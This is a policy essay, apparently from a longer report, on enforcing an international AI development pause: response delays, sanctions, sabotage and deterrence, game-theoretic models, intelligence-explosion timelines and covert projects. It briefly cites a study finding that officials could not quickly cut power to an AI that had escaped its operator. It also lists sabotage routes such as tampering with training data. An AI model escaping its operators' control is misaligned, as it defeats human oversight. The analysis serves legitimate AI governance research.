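If each step took three weeks, the whole response would take 12 weeks, which would be fast enough to stop a 290-day training run if inspectors found it in the first 206 days. But a 29-day run would finish while governments were still establishing who was responsible.

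Judging the evidence too quickly is also risky. In 1987 the United States charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation of a treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests. Hafemeister, who worked on the issue at the State Department, recalls that six government bodies split three to three and President Ronald Reagan broke the tie. The bodies disagreed about how to convert seismic signals into explosive power, because the rock at the Soviet site differed from the rock in Nevada. The United States withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site. Inspectors who estimate the size of an AI training run from a building's electricity use could make a similar mistake.

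Even correct evidence may not persuade other governments. Roberts says that many American allies came to distrust US accusations after the Reagan administration failed to prove that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts adds that governments may also find it convenient to dispute the evidence, since accepting it would pressure them to join in the punishment.

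Attributing a violation to a government would be easy if inspectors found a secret government laboratory, but harder if a company was training the model in rented data centers in several countries. The company's government might say it knew nothing and offer to stop the work. Other governments should probably accept if they can watch the shutdown, because a cooperative government can stop a training run more safely than an attack can.

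A government that finds a violation might not be able to stop it quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examined whether American officials could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It found that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. If the operator refused to help, officials would probably have to go to court, and on-site generators might keep the computers running after the grid connection failed, as backup power did in two recent cases.

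An agreement could save time by specifying in advance what counts as proof, who judges it, and how the other parties may respond. It could also require a suspect cluster to stop running as soon as a serious check fails, while the parties continue to argue about the violation. A wrongly suspected owner would lose a few days of work, which is much less harmful than a mistaken missile strike. Governments can reasonably act on weaker evidence if their actions are easy to reverse.

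### Restarting, sanctions and force

The simplest response to cheating on a pause is to resume one's own development. This is lawful if the agreement allows it, and it doesn't require anyone else's consent or finding every hidden chip. How fast it works depends on preparation. A government that kept its research teams together and its chips running could restart within days, but it could also start cheating just as quickly, so being more ready to respond gives the other side more to fear.

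Sanctions usually take longer to hurt than a training run takes to finish. They would be most useful against a project that still needed imported chips or spare parts. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has less left to threaten. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes that governments agree publicly to punish any violator by more than it gained. This is close to Iklé's punitive response and has the same difficulty: after a violation, the governments must be willing to accept the harm that punishing it does to themselves.

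The remaining options are sabotage and physical attack. An attack could stop a training run within hours, but only if the attacker knew where the chips were. It would also have to come before the violator copied the finished model elsewhere. Israel faced a similar deadline in Syria, where it wanted to strike the reactor before it started operating. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in Syria and Iran, but neither of those countries had nuclear weapons, whereas a strike on a data center in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power.

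### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose basing deterrence on the threat of sabotage. They argue that a rival with superintelligence could dominate every other state if it kept control of the system, and that everyone could die if it lost control. States would therefore disable such a project before it was finished, and if every state expects this, none has much reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe that it already exists without any treaty.

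A state could respond to a violation in stages, beginning by spying on the violator's AI project. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data or by making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the project's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Missile strikes would come next, and then attacks or threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They also doubt that the violator could protect the project by building underground, since construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the work in the meantime.

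Verification and MAIM could complement each other. Inspections would show which data centers were doing ordinary commercial work, so rivals would not attack them by mistake. States that inspectors caught cheating would face the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend putting large data centers far from cities and making the stages of escalation clear beforehand, so that neither side mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

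Critics doubt that states could tell when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than MAIM assumes. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that companies are approaching this point gradually, so no single step will clearly justify an attack, and that once the recursion begins there may be too little time to respond. MIRI also finds the argument circular, because states are supposed to win access for inspectors by threatening sabotage but need that access to know when to carry out the threat.

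Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. This is a fair answer for a government deciding whether to start something obviously provocative, but it is less reassuring about one that is already close to the line and sincerely believes it hasn't crossed it.

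MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. An AI developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier saved copy. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress. Delaying a forbidden training run would be a poor punishment, but under an agreement it could give governments more time to settle the evidence and choose a stronger response.

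Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, raise the objection closest to Iklé's. They argue that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or its rivals sabotage it, so it has little to lose by trying. In the deterrence condition, P is then almost equal to C, so only near-certain detection and sabotage would deter. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would lose more than the project. It would have to spend heavily on protecting it, and if it ignored early attacks, its rivals would escalate. Deterrence therefore ultimately depends on the threat of a wider conflict, which is the threat a government would be most reluctant to carry out.

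Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists difficult attribution and uncertain retaliation among the ways AI differs from nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja say this misunderstands MAIM, which is a policy of preemption. A saboteur attacks the project itself, so the attack works whether or not the victim knows who did it. They are right that retaliation isn't necessary, but anonymous sabotage is a poor warning, because a government that sees its training run fail for no obvious reason may not realize that it has provoked anyone.

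### Would the victim really restart the race?

Resuming development avoids most of these problems, but the threat to resume has to be believable. Once a violation is found, the victim can race or keep waiting. Gan shows that it will race only if the control over the future it expects to regain is worth more than the added cost and danger.

In the baseline example, restarting is worth 1.2 to the victim because it offers a 60% chance of surviving the race with half of the control. The extra development cost (0.6) and the extra risk of catastrophe (0.2) total 0.8, so the victim would restart. With the other numbers unchanged, the threat to restart would not be believable if a race carried more than about a 53% risk of catastrophe.

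Gan also examines a more dangerous scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk and a completed three-year pause only 2.3%. Restarting would then regain just 0.4, less than the extra development cost alone, because the leader would have only a 20% chance of surviving to use its share of control. A leader that caught the follower cheating would therefore prefer to keep waiting. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it.

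Safety research during the pause makes a later race less deadly, so the threat to restart the race becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the baseline price of monitoring, the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. For the first six months, the two countries would have to trust each other or rely on some other threat.

A more dangerous race makes a pause more valuable to both countries, but it also makes them less willing to enforce the pause by racing. Sabotage has an advantage over racing because disabling the violator's project reduces the danger of catastrophe from AI, while racing adds to it. The victim of the violation would have to weigh that advantage against the risk of war, which Gan's game leaves out.

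### What a month's delay costs

Even a believable threat can be carried out too late. Gan subtracts the time needed to restart, called the "implementation delay", from the time the follower would need to catch up. Time spent arguing about the evidence would shorten the response window in the same way. The window also shrinks as computing power grows during the pause, so the slower the response, the sooner the agreement can no longer hold. The table uses the milder baseline payoffs and a planned pause of 36 months.

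| Delay in responding | Last month the agreement can hold | Last month if monitoring costs half as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 31.8 |
| One month | 14.8 | 30.6 |
| Two months | 10.9 | 25.4 |

At the baseline price of monitoring, each month of delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months. Cheaper monitoring offsets much of this loss. At half the baseline price, the agreement lasts longer than the baseline version even if the response takes two months. The figure of 31.8 is the point after which the pause would end on schedule before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies.

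In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, and at the baseline price the agreement requires a response window of at least 6.9 months. If responding took more than about 5.1 months, the agreement could not hold even on its first day. The payoffs are illustrative, so the exact limit means little, but past responses were slow by comparison. Israel, acting alone and in secret, took about six months to go from photographs of the Syrian reactor to bombing it.

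## Could AI progress outrun detection?

Israel could take six months to respond to the Syrian reactor because a half-built reactor changes slowly. A hidden AI project might change much faster. If AI systems took over AI research, they could build better systems, which would then do the research faster still. Researchers call this runaway process an intelligence explosion. The project might go from ordinary to overwhelming capability while other governments were still debating the satellite images.

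Suppose again that other governments have a 15% chance each year of finding a hidden project and need 12 weeks to respond. If the project takes five years to succeed, they have about a 54% chance of finding it in time. If it takes one year, they have a 12% chance, and if it takes four months, less than 2%. Halving the response time to six weeks would raise the chance in the four-month case only to about 3.5%.

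These odds cover only the period after the project begins in earnest. Inspectors might notice the preparations before then, and if the final stage is very short, those preparations are almost the only evidence they have.

### The feedback loop

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates how fast the process could go. The estimate starts on the day a company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It holds the company's compute constant from then on and tracks only improvements in software, meaning algorithms, data and everything else besides compute that makes AI better.

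In their model, research needs both thinking and experiments. Better software gets more thinking out of the same chips, and the extra thinking improves the software further. The compute for experiments doesn't grow, so it limits how fast the software improves.

Thirty copies of an AI, each running at 30 times human speed, do 900 times as much thinking as one person, but they don't make progress 900 times faster, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and still have to wait for experiments. Davidson and Houlden expect software to improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

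Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on a number called r. Each improvement adds thinking power, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries. If r is above 1, the added thinking outweighs the added difficulty. Each doubling of software efficiency takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p measures how much extra researchers help. Suppose that doubling the AI workforce on the same compute makes progress 23% faster, so that p is about 0.3. At the median estimate of r, which is 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, and after ten doublings progress is about 40% faster. At the top of the range, 3.6, it is four and a half times as fast. At the bottom, 0.4, each doubling takes 37% longer than the last and the explosion fizzles out. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that progress accelerates, at least at first.

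Progress can't accelerate forever, because at some point no algorithm could get more out of the chips. They estimate that this limit is 6 to 16 factors of ten away, or 6 to 16 years at the recent pace, but admit that this is largely guesswork. Their simulations give the following chances.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
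| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could barely keep a passage coherent, and ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

Other estimates vary widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, wrote in 2013 of an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds". Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. Gan cites forecasts from the AI Futures Project of the time between AI that automates coding and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The median forecasts lie between 9 and 18 months, but each forecast also leaves a 10% chance of a much slower transition, lasting at least 3.6 years in one case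 and at least 15.5 years in another.

Much of the disagreement is about experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that thinking can always partly replace compute. A researcher without enough compute for a large test might design a cleverer small one or get more out of old results. If such substitutes run out, progress will depend on how many experiments the chips can run, and a million extra AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting to use them. Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody stops to check whether the new systems are safe, which may be unrealistic for a public company but might be accurate for a secret project in a hurry.

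The acceleration may also concentrate progress near the end. In the 18-month transition that Gan uses as a baseline, the first half of the gain in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three. If spies reported that a hidden project had made half the gain, governments that needed 12 weeks to respond would have almost no time to spare.

### Is AI research already speeding up?

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organizational investment.

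At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to improve its successors, was a significant factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*).

The October report is better evidence about speed because it contains measurements, while Kavukcuoglu's remark includes no figure for how much faster anything went. Both could be true, because if discoveries are getting harder to find, AI might be doing much of the research just to keep progress on its old trend.

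A steady trend today is only weak evidence against an explosion later. The process Davidson and Houlden describe starts when AI has replaced all the researchers. While people are still involved in most of the changes, they may limit the pace, so the last stage of automation could speed up progress much more than the earlier stages did.

There are signs that limited compute for experiments is becoming less of a constraint on AI progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments on eight open-ended research tasks, with a fixed coding agent running them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. AI's efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The tasks cover much less than a full research program, and nobody knows how long the doubling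 will last. Still, a hidden project could run few experiments, so it would benefit most from an AI that wastes fewer of them.

Forecasters still disagree widely about how fast AI will advance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in 2026 thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he cites AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason. Two weeks later, in Patel's debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

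A one-in-five chance within about two years is high for something that could defeat an inspection system. Even if Erdil's forecast is right, governments that planned only for its median would be taking a large risk.

### Could a hidden project do it with few chips?

Davidson and Houlden's estimates are for a leading company with all its chips. A hidden project would have fewer chips for running experiments and AI researchers. Plan A relies on this handicap. Its covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents and competes with legal projects that use roughly half of the world's 200 million for AI research, about 200 times as many.

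How much this slows the hidden project depends on how strongly compute affects the pace of research. Gan assumes that the pace rises with the square root of compute, so quadrupling the chips doubles the speed. A project with 1/200 of the compute would then move at about 1/14 of the speed and take about 14 years to do what the others did in one. If the pace rose only with the cube root, it would take about six years. Companies would also duplicate some of each other's work, which would narrow the gap further.

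The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade is therefore plausible, but it depends on a relationship that nobody has measured well. In *Introducing Plan A*, the estimate applies to a cheater with all of the untraced 1.5% of the world's compute, or about three million H100-equivalents in the scenario. A project with only 500,000 H100-equivalents should need even longer.

Both calculations assume that the hidden project must do its own research. If it could get the right algorithms from someone else, a shortage of chips would matter much less. Davidson and Houlden consider a case in which training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 FLOP. At 40% of their rated speed, 500,000 H100s could do that in about 19 months. They also estimate that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. A gain that large would cut the requirement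 to 10^24 FLOP, which the same chips could perform in under an hour and a half.

An estimate of a decade is therefore mostly time spent discovering what to do, and a hidden project could learn much of that from Plan A's public research.

The AI Futures Project proposes getting most of the AI progress allowed under a treaty from more chips, because algorithms spread much more easily than chips. Regulators would steer the remaining software research toward methods that are hard to use elsewhere, such as those that work only on very large clusters, suit only particular hardware, or require enormous collections of practice tasks. Mandatory publication would also remove much of the profit in finding a better algorithm, because a company could not keep it to itself.

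This would help with gradual improvements, but a fundamentally better way of training AI is harder to guard against. The group accepts that hidden projects would immediately pick up any such discovery made in the open. Restricting publication wouldn't solve the problem. If American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the discovery and each could use it in secret, so the restrictions would mainly keep it from everybody else.

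Even without a leak, a hidden project could use AI systems to rediscover algorithms that the agreement had banned. Its shortage of compute would be a real obstacle, because many ideas that look promising in small tests fail in larger ones. But the obstacle shrinks as AI gets better at choosing experiments. If the efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measured kept doubling every three months for a year, each chip used for experiments would do the work that 16 did at the start. The legal projects would gain as much, so the hidden one would be no closer to catching up with them, but it would still reach any fixed level of danger sooner.

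The date of the agreement matters too. Plan A's deal begins a year before AI automates coding. The AI Futures Project considers hidden projects much more worrying if a deal begins later, because the cheater then starts with AI that can already do much of the research. AI already writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, so there may be little time left before coding is automated.

Secrecy would be difficult for a project of this size. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists leaks, spies and energy use as obstacles, and adds that training a powerful model may require feedback from many customers. 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw more than 200 MW, even at the efficiency Epoch AI expects of the Omaha data center in 2028. That is over 20 times the size at which every site in Clymer's sample was recognized in satellite images. Dividing the chips among smaller sites would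 make large experiments harder.

All of this assumes that dangerous AI will continue to need a lot of hardware. Alexander accepts in *Introducing Plan A* that this won't always be true. Once researchers can train a dangerous system on the equipment of a university department, any country could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and no agreement between distrustful governments could be safe. He expects this to become a pressing problem within a few decades, though a sudden discovery could bring it much closer.

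### The agreement clock

The time other governments have to respond to cheating can also shrink while everyone is complying, because compute keeps growing during a pause and a follower that cheats later has more to use. Gan calls this the agreement clock.

A follower, for example, might be six months behind the leader and advance by one unit of capability a month, which puts it six units behind. Each month it gets 0.8 units by copying the leader and 0.2 from its own research. Then the leader pauses and the follower secretly carries on.

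At first the follower closes the gap quickly, but it soon has less left to copy. Copying removes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. After six months the follower still has 1.9 units to go, and it needs another six months to cover them. A six-month lead therefore gives the leader 12 months to respond. With constant research speed, Gan's formula for the catch-up time is

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

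where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month (0.133 here), G is the gap (6) and a is the follower's own research (0.2 a month). The result is 12.1 months.

Now suppose both countries comply for a year before the follower cheats. The gap is still six units, but the follower's own research is twice as fast, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. The follower's speed is therefore 0.4 instead of 0.2, and catching up takes 8.2 months. After two years of compliance, the speed is 0.8 and catching up takes 5.2 months.

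Gan's full simulation also lets research accelerate while the follower is catching up. Its times also start at 12 months but fall slightly more slowly. The table uses those times, along with the baseline payoffs and price of monitoring from Gan's detection game, in which a race is worth 1.0 to each country.

| Month in which cheating starts | Time to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
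|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

As the catch-up time falls, inspectors have to find cheating faster, which costs more. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, but it is barely worth having at month 18 and stops being worth having at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below the 6.9 months that the agreement needs. At month 24 the two governments could still deter cheating if they paid enough, but each would be better off racing.

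A treaty with a fixed detection deadline would gradually stop working. Suppose it required inspectors to find violations within a year, which would be fast enough for cheating that began on the first day. If the follower began cheating at month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met their deadline, but the follower would have overtaken the leader about six weeks earlier.

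How fast compute grows makes a large difference. If it doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement could hold only until month 10.9. The length of the intelligence explosion hardly matters. When Gan doubles it from 18 months to 36, the last month the agreement could hold moves only from 18.9 to 19.1, partly because Gan adjusts the slower version so that the follower still takes 12 months to catch up at the start.

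### Closer rivals

In Gan's baseline, the follower's own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute, and the follower keeps pace mainly by copying. In the next table, the follower is more self-sufficient but still six months behind.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Speed of its own research relative to the leader's | Time to catch up at the start | Last month the agreement can hold |
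|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (baseline) | 13% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months | Cannot start |
| None | 100% | 4.4 months | Cannot start |

Copying the leader helps a rival less as the gap narrows, but the rival's own research doesn't slow down. A rival with as much compute as the leader could therefore erase a six-month lead in 4.4 months, and deterring cheating from the first day would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. An agreement with such a rival could start only if the leader were at least 11.6 months ahead, or 7.3 months ahead if the rival had half the leader's compute.

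Cheaper monitoring could make some of these agreements workable. At half the baseline price, the agreement needs a window of only about 3.4 months, so a pause with the equal-compute rival could begin. But Gan's formula implies that the pause would last only about five months before the catch-up time became too short again.

The baseline's 12-month window depends on the 81% share attributed to copying, which nobody has measured. Gan derives that share from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a rival four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. If China relies less on copying than this, the response window is shorter than 12 months.

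If two countries have equally capable AI, any secret progress would put the cheat ahead, so inspectors could never detect the cheating before the cheat took the lead. An agreement is therefore possible only if a small lead is harmless. Gan measures a decisive lead in months of full-speed progress at the start of the pause. If a six-month lead were decisive, no agreement could start. If it took nine months, an agreement could hold until month 5.7, and if it took 12, until month 12.4.

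Compute growth also shrinks these margins. Progress that takes 12 months at the start of the pause takes about seven months one year into the pause and less than four months two years in.

The leader can cheat too, and Gan's baseline gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, even though the leader's chips are also multiplying. If that time also shrinks, the baseline agreement lasts only until month 12.4. If the leader expects a race to give it 55% of the control over the future instead of half, the follower has less to gain from complying, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8.

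### Assumptions behind the dates

Gan assumes that the payoffs and the cost of monitoring stay fixed throughout the pause and that there are no false alarms. Allowing for false alarms or impatient governments would probably make the dates earlier. A government that cares much more about this year than next would worry less about being caught late, so other governments would need more monitoring to deter it.

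A larger assumption is that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower overtakes it. In Gan's own simulation, the leader can recover. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower gets ahead, but then it has nobody left to copy and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The time the follower takes to overtake therefore matters only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

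Gan also assumes the follower cheats with its whole national program. This could describe a government that secretly used its declared data centers for forbidden research, but a covert project would have only a small fraction of the program's chips. If it had 1% of them, its own research would be a tenth as fast under the square-root rule, and the simple formula would give a catch-up time of about 28 months instead of 12.

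Even 28 months is probably too short, because the formula assumes copying takes no effort, and a project with few chips would struggle to reproduce what it copied. It is still far shorter than Plan A's decade, mostly because the two estimates measure different things. Gan's follower only has to match a leader that has stopped, while Plan A's covert project has to gain a decisive advantage over legal projects with far more chips.

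Gan's clock runs because compute grows, so it may not run for a covert project whose hidden stock of chips is fixed. The stock would not grow if inspectors traced every new chip. The project could still gain time from better algorithms, which the clock leaves out.

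## Could one successful violation be decisive?

Even a slow violation can defeat deterrence. Suppose a hidden AI project needs ten years, and other governments have an 80% chance of finding it before then. Although most inspectors would be very pleased with that detection rate, a government that expected success to give it permanent control over its rivals might still think the 20% chance of finishing undetected worth taking.

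### Raising the prize

In Gan's baseline example, complying is worth 2.5 to a government, being caught cheating is worth 1.0, and getting away with it is worth 3.2. Deterring cheating then requires at least a 32% chance of timely detection. The table shows results for higher values of getting away with cheating, under three different assumptions.

| Value of getting away with cheating | Detection needed if being caught is worth 1 | Detection needed if being caught is worth −100 | Detection needed if shared control gains value too |
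|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 32% | 0.7% | 32% |
| 10 | 83% | 7% | 57% |
| 100 | 98.5% | 49% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 91% | 70% |

If the prize for cheating is 100 and nothing else changes, deterrence requires a 98.5% chance of detection. Inspectors with a 15% chance of finding a hidden project each year would need about 26 years to reach that. The two countries in Gan's example wouldn't pay for much faster detection. Reaching 98.5% within the 12-month response window would cost each of them 9.4, but the pause is worth only 1.5 more to each than a race.

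These figures assume that only outright victory becomes more valuable. But in Gan's game, a complying country keeps half the control over the future, so if control is worth more, complying is worth more too. The last column applies Gan's formulas to that case, and the required probability never exceeds 70%. The countries would also be willing to spend more on monitoring. With a prize of 100, each would gain about 20 by cooperating and need to spend only 2.6 on deterrence.

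So a large prize isn't enough to make cheating undeterrable. The government must also value sole control much more than twice as highly as a half share. A government that mainly wants safety and wealth might be nearly as happy with half of an enormous future as with all of it, but a government that regards its rival's survival as a threat would not be.

### Would anyone believe in a heavy penalty?

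A heavier penalty can offset a larger prize. If the payoff for being caught is −100, a 49% chance of detection is enough to deter a country from cheating for a prize of 100. That is almost exactly the highest chance of detection that Gan's two countries would pay for.

It is hard to say what such a penalty would be. Being caught would have to be worse than complying by about as much as permanent dominance would be better. No penalty in Gan's game is that large, since even a country that advances its AI and dies in the resulting catastrophe ends up with −0.8. Trade sanctions would be far too weak. Rivals would probably have to threaten to go to war or bring down the government, and the cheat would have to believe them.

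If the cheat thinks its rivals would impose the penalty only half the time and would otherwise just resume the race, the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 49% to 65%. If it thinks they would impose the penalty only one time in ten, the probability needed rises to 89%.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity". One data center looks much like another. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly suggests that governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to their sovereignty.

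Hendrycks and colleagues recall two precedents for considering such an attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. The United States attacked neither country, and both built nuclear arsenals.

The belief that AI will be decisive makes cheating more tempting, but it also makes the threat of a violent response more credible. If every government holds this belief, the two effects partly cancel out. The worst case is that one government cheats because it expects a decisive advantage, and its rivals don't see the advantage it is about to gain. This is quite possible. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it.

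### What a first bomb doesn't win

A state that secretly builds a nuclear weapon gains something valuable, but doing so doesn't disarm other states. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and could not stop the Soviet Union from becoming the second.

North Korea is a more recent example, which the political scientist James Fearon discusses in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. They have not enabled it to conquer South Korea or dictate to the United States. A state that cheats to get nuclear weapons therefore gains mostly safety, and other nuclear powers can still deter it after inspectors have failed.

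Detecting a violation too late might do less harm under a nuclear treaty than under an AI treaty. If inspectors find a bomb program a year too late, governments are worse off but can still contain the new nuclear state. They may be unable to do anything about a superintelligence discovered that late.

### The case that AI could be decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for "complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that after a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against a country with nuclear weapons.

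Some argue that one violation could be decisive because superintelligence would speed up the invention of every other weapon. Rendall and colleagues cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. At that rate, a one-year lead would be worth about ten years of ordinary progress. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that had the only superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

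They distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most disputes without affecting their nuclear weapons, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's power and water systems. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile missile launcher or by building a missile defense that nothing could get through. A lead of this kind might last for years or indefinitely, since its holder could stop anyone else from catching up.

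Only a strategic monopoly would justify valuing the prize at something like 100 or 1,000. Subnuclear dominance would still be worth more than a first bomb, and it seems considerably easier to get.

### Why a lead might not be enough

Fearon doubts that any AI could provide a strategic monopoly. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker must destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of things have to work the first time, without a rehearsal under real conditions. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all.

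The defender can also make the task harder. It can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move submarines into a lake where enemy ships can't follow. If missile defenses became very good, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control the minds of the people in charge of the weapons, but he says nuclear weapons might not be among the most serious problems in that case.

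Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas asking how humans could defeat them. Fearon answers that if we may assume AI has any power that physics allows, no policy can protect anyone and there is nothing to discuss. That is a good reason not to base plans on that assumption, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. His argument is most convincing for AI that is moderately better than people, and it gets weaker as the gap grows.

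Even a brilliant weapon design has to be manufactured. Fearon notes that a better drone swarm requires production lines, trained units and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses the work of Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think countries are unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance, because earlier general-purpose technologies spread slowly through armed forces.

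This matters for verification because factories are visible. If a state secretly trained a superintelligence and then began building millions of robots and drones, other governments would have a second chance to notice the violation and to bomb the factories. That chance would be best under an agreement like the MIRI draft, if the rest of the world had few advanced chips and robots. Under Plan A, the cheat could try to use the robots and data centers that the legal economy had already built. Some attacks also need hardly any industry. A cyberattack on a power grid requires computers and access to the grid's systems, so a project could launch a serious attack from a hidden server room without building anything a satellite could see.

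A third reply is that a cheater's lead may be too small or too short to be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. To get far enough ahead, a cheater would have to stop its rivals from copying its methods, stealing its models or sabotaging its data centers. On a five-level scale of computer security, they put AI companies at level two or three, and only level five would keep out a determined operation by a leading state.

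This argument is strong for an open race but applies poorly to a secret violation. Spies can't steal a model from a laboratory they don't know about, and saboteurs can't attack it. An agreement may also have stopped the rivals' own research, so the cheat's lead would grow faster than in an open race. The argument applies again once the project is discovered, which is another reason to find it while the lead is small.

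Whether one violation is decisive also depends on what the cheat needs to achieve. In Gan's simulation, a follower that overtakes a paused leader still doesn't finish first. If winning means being the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, the follower's cheating fails even though nobody catches it. It succeeds only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example in a cyberattack, before the leader restarts.

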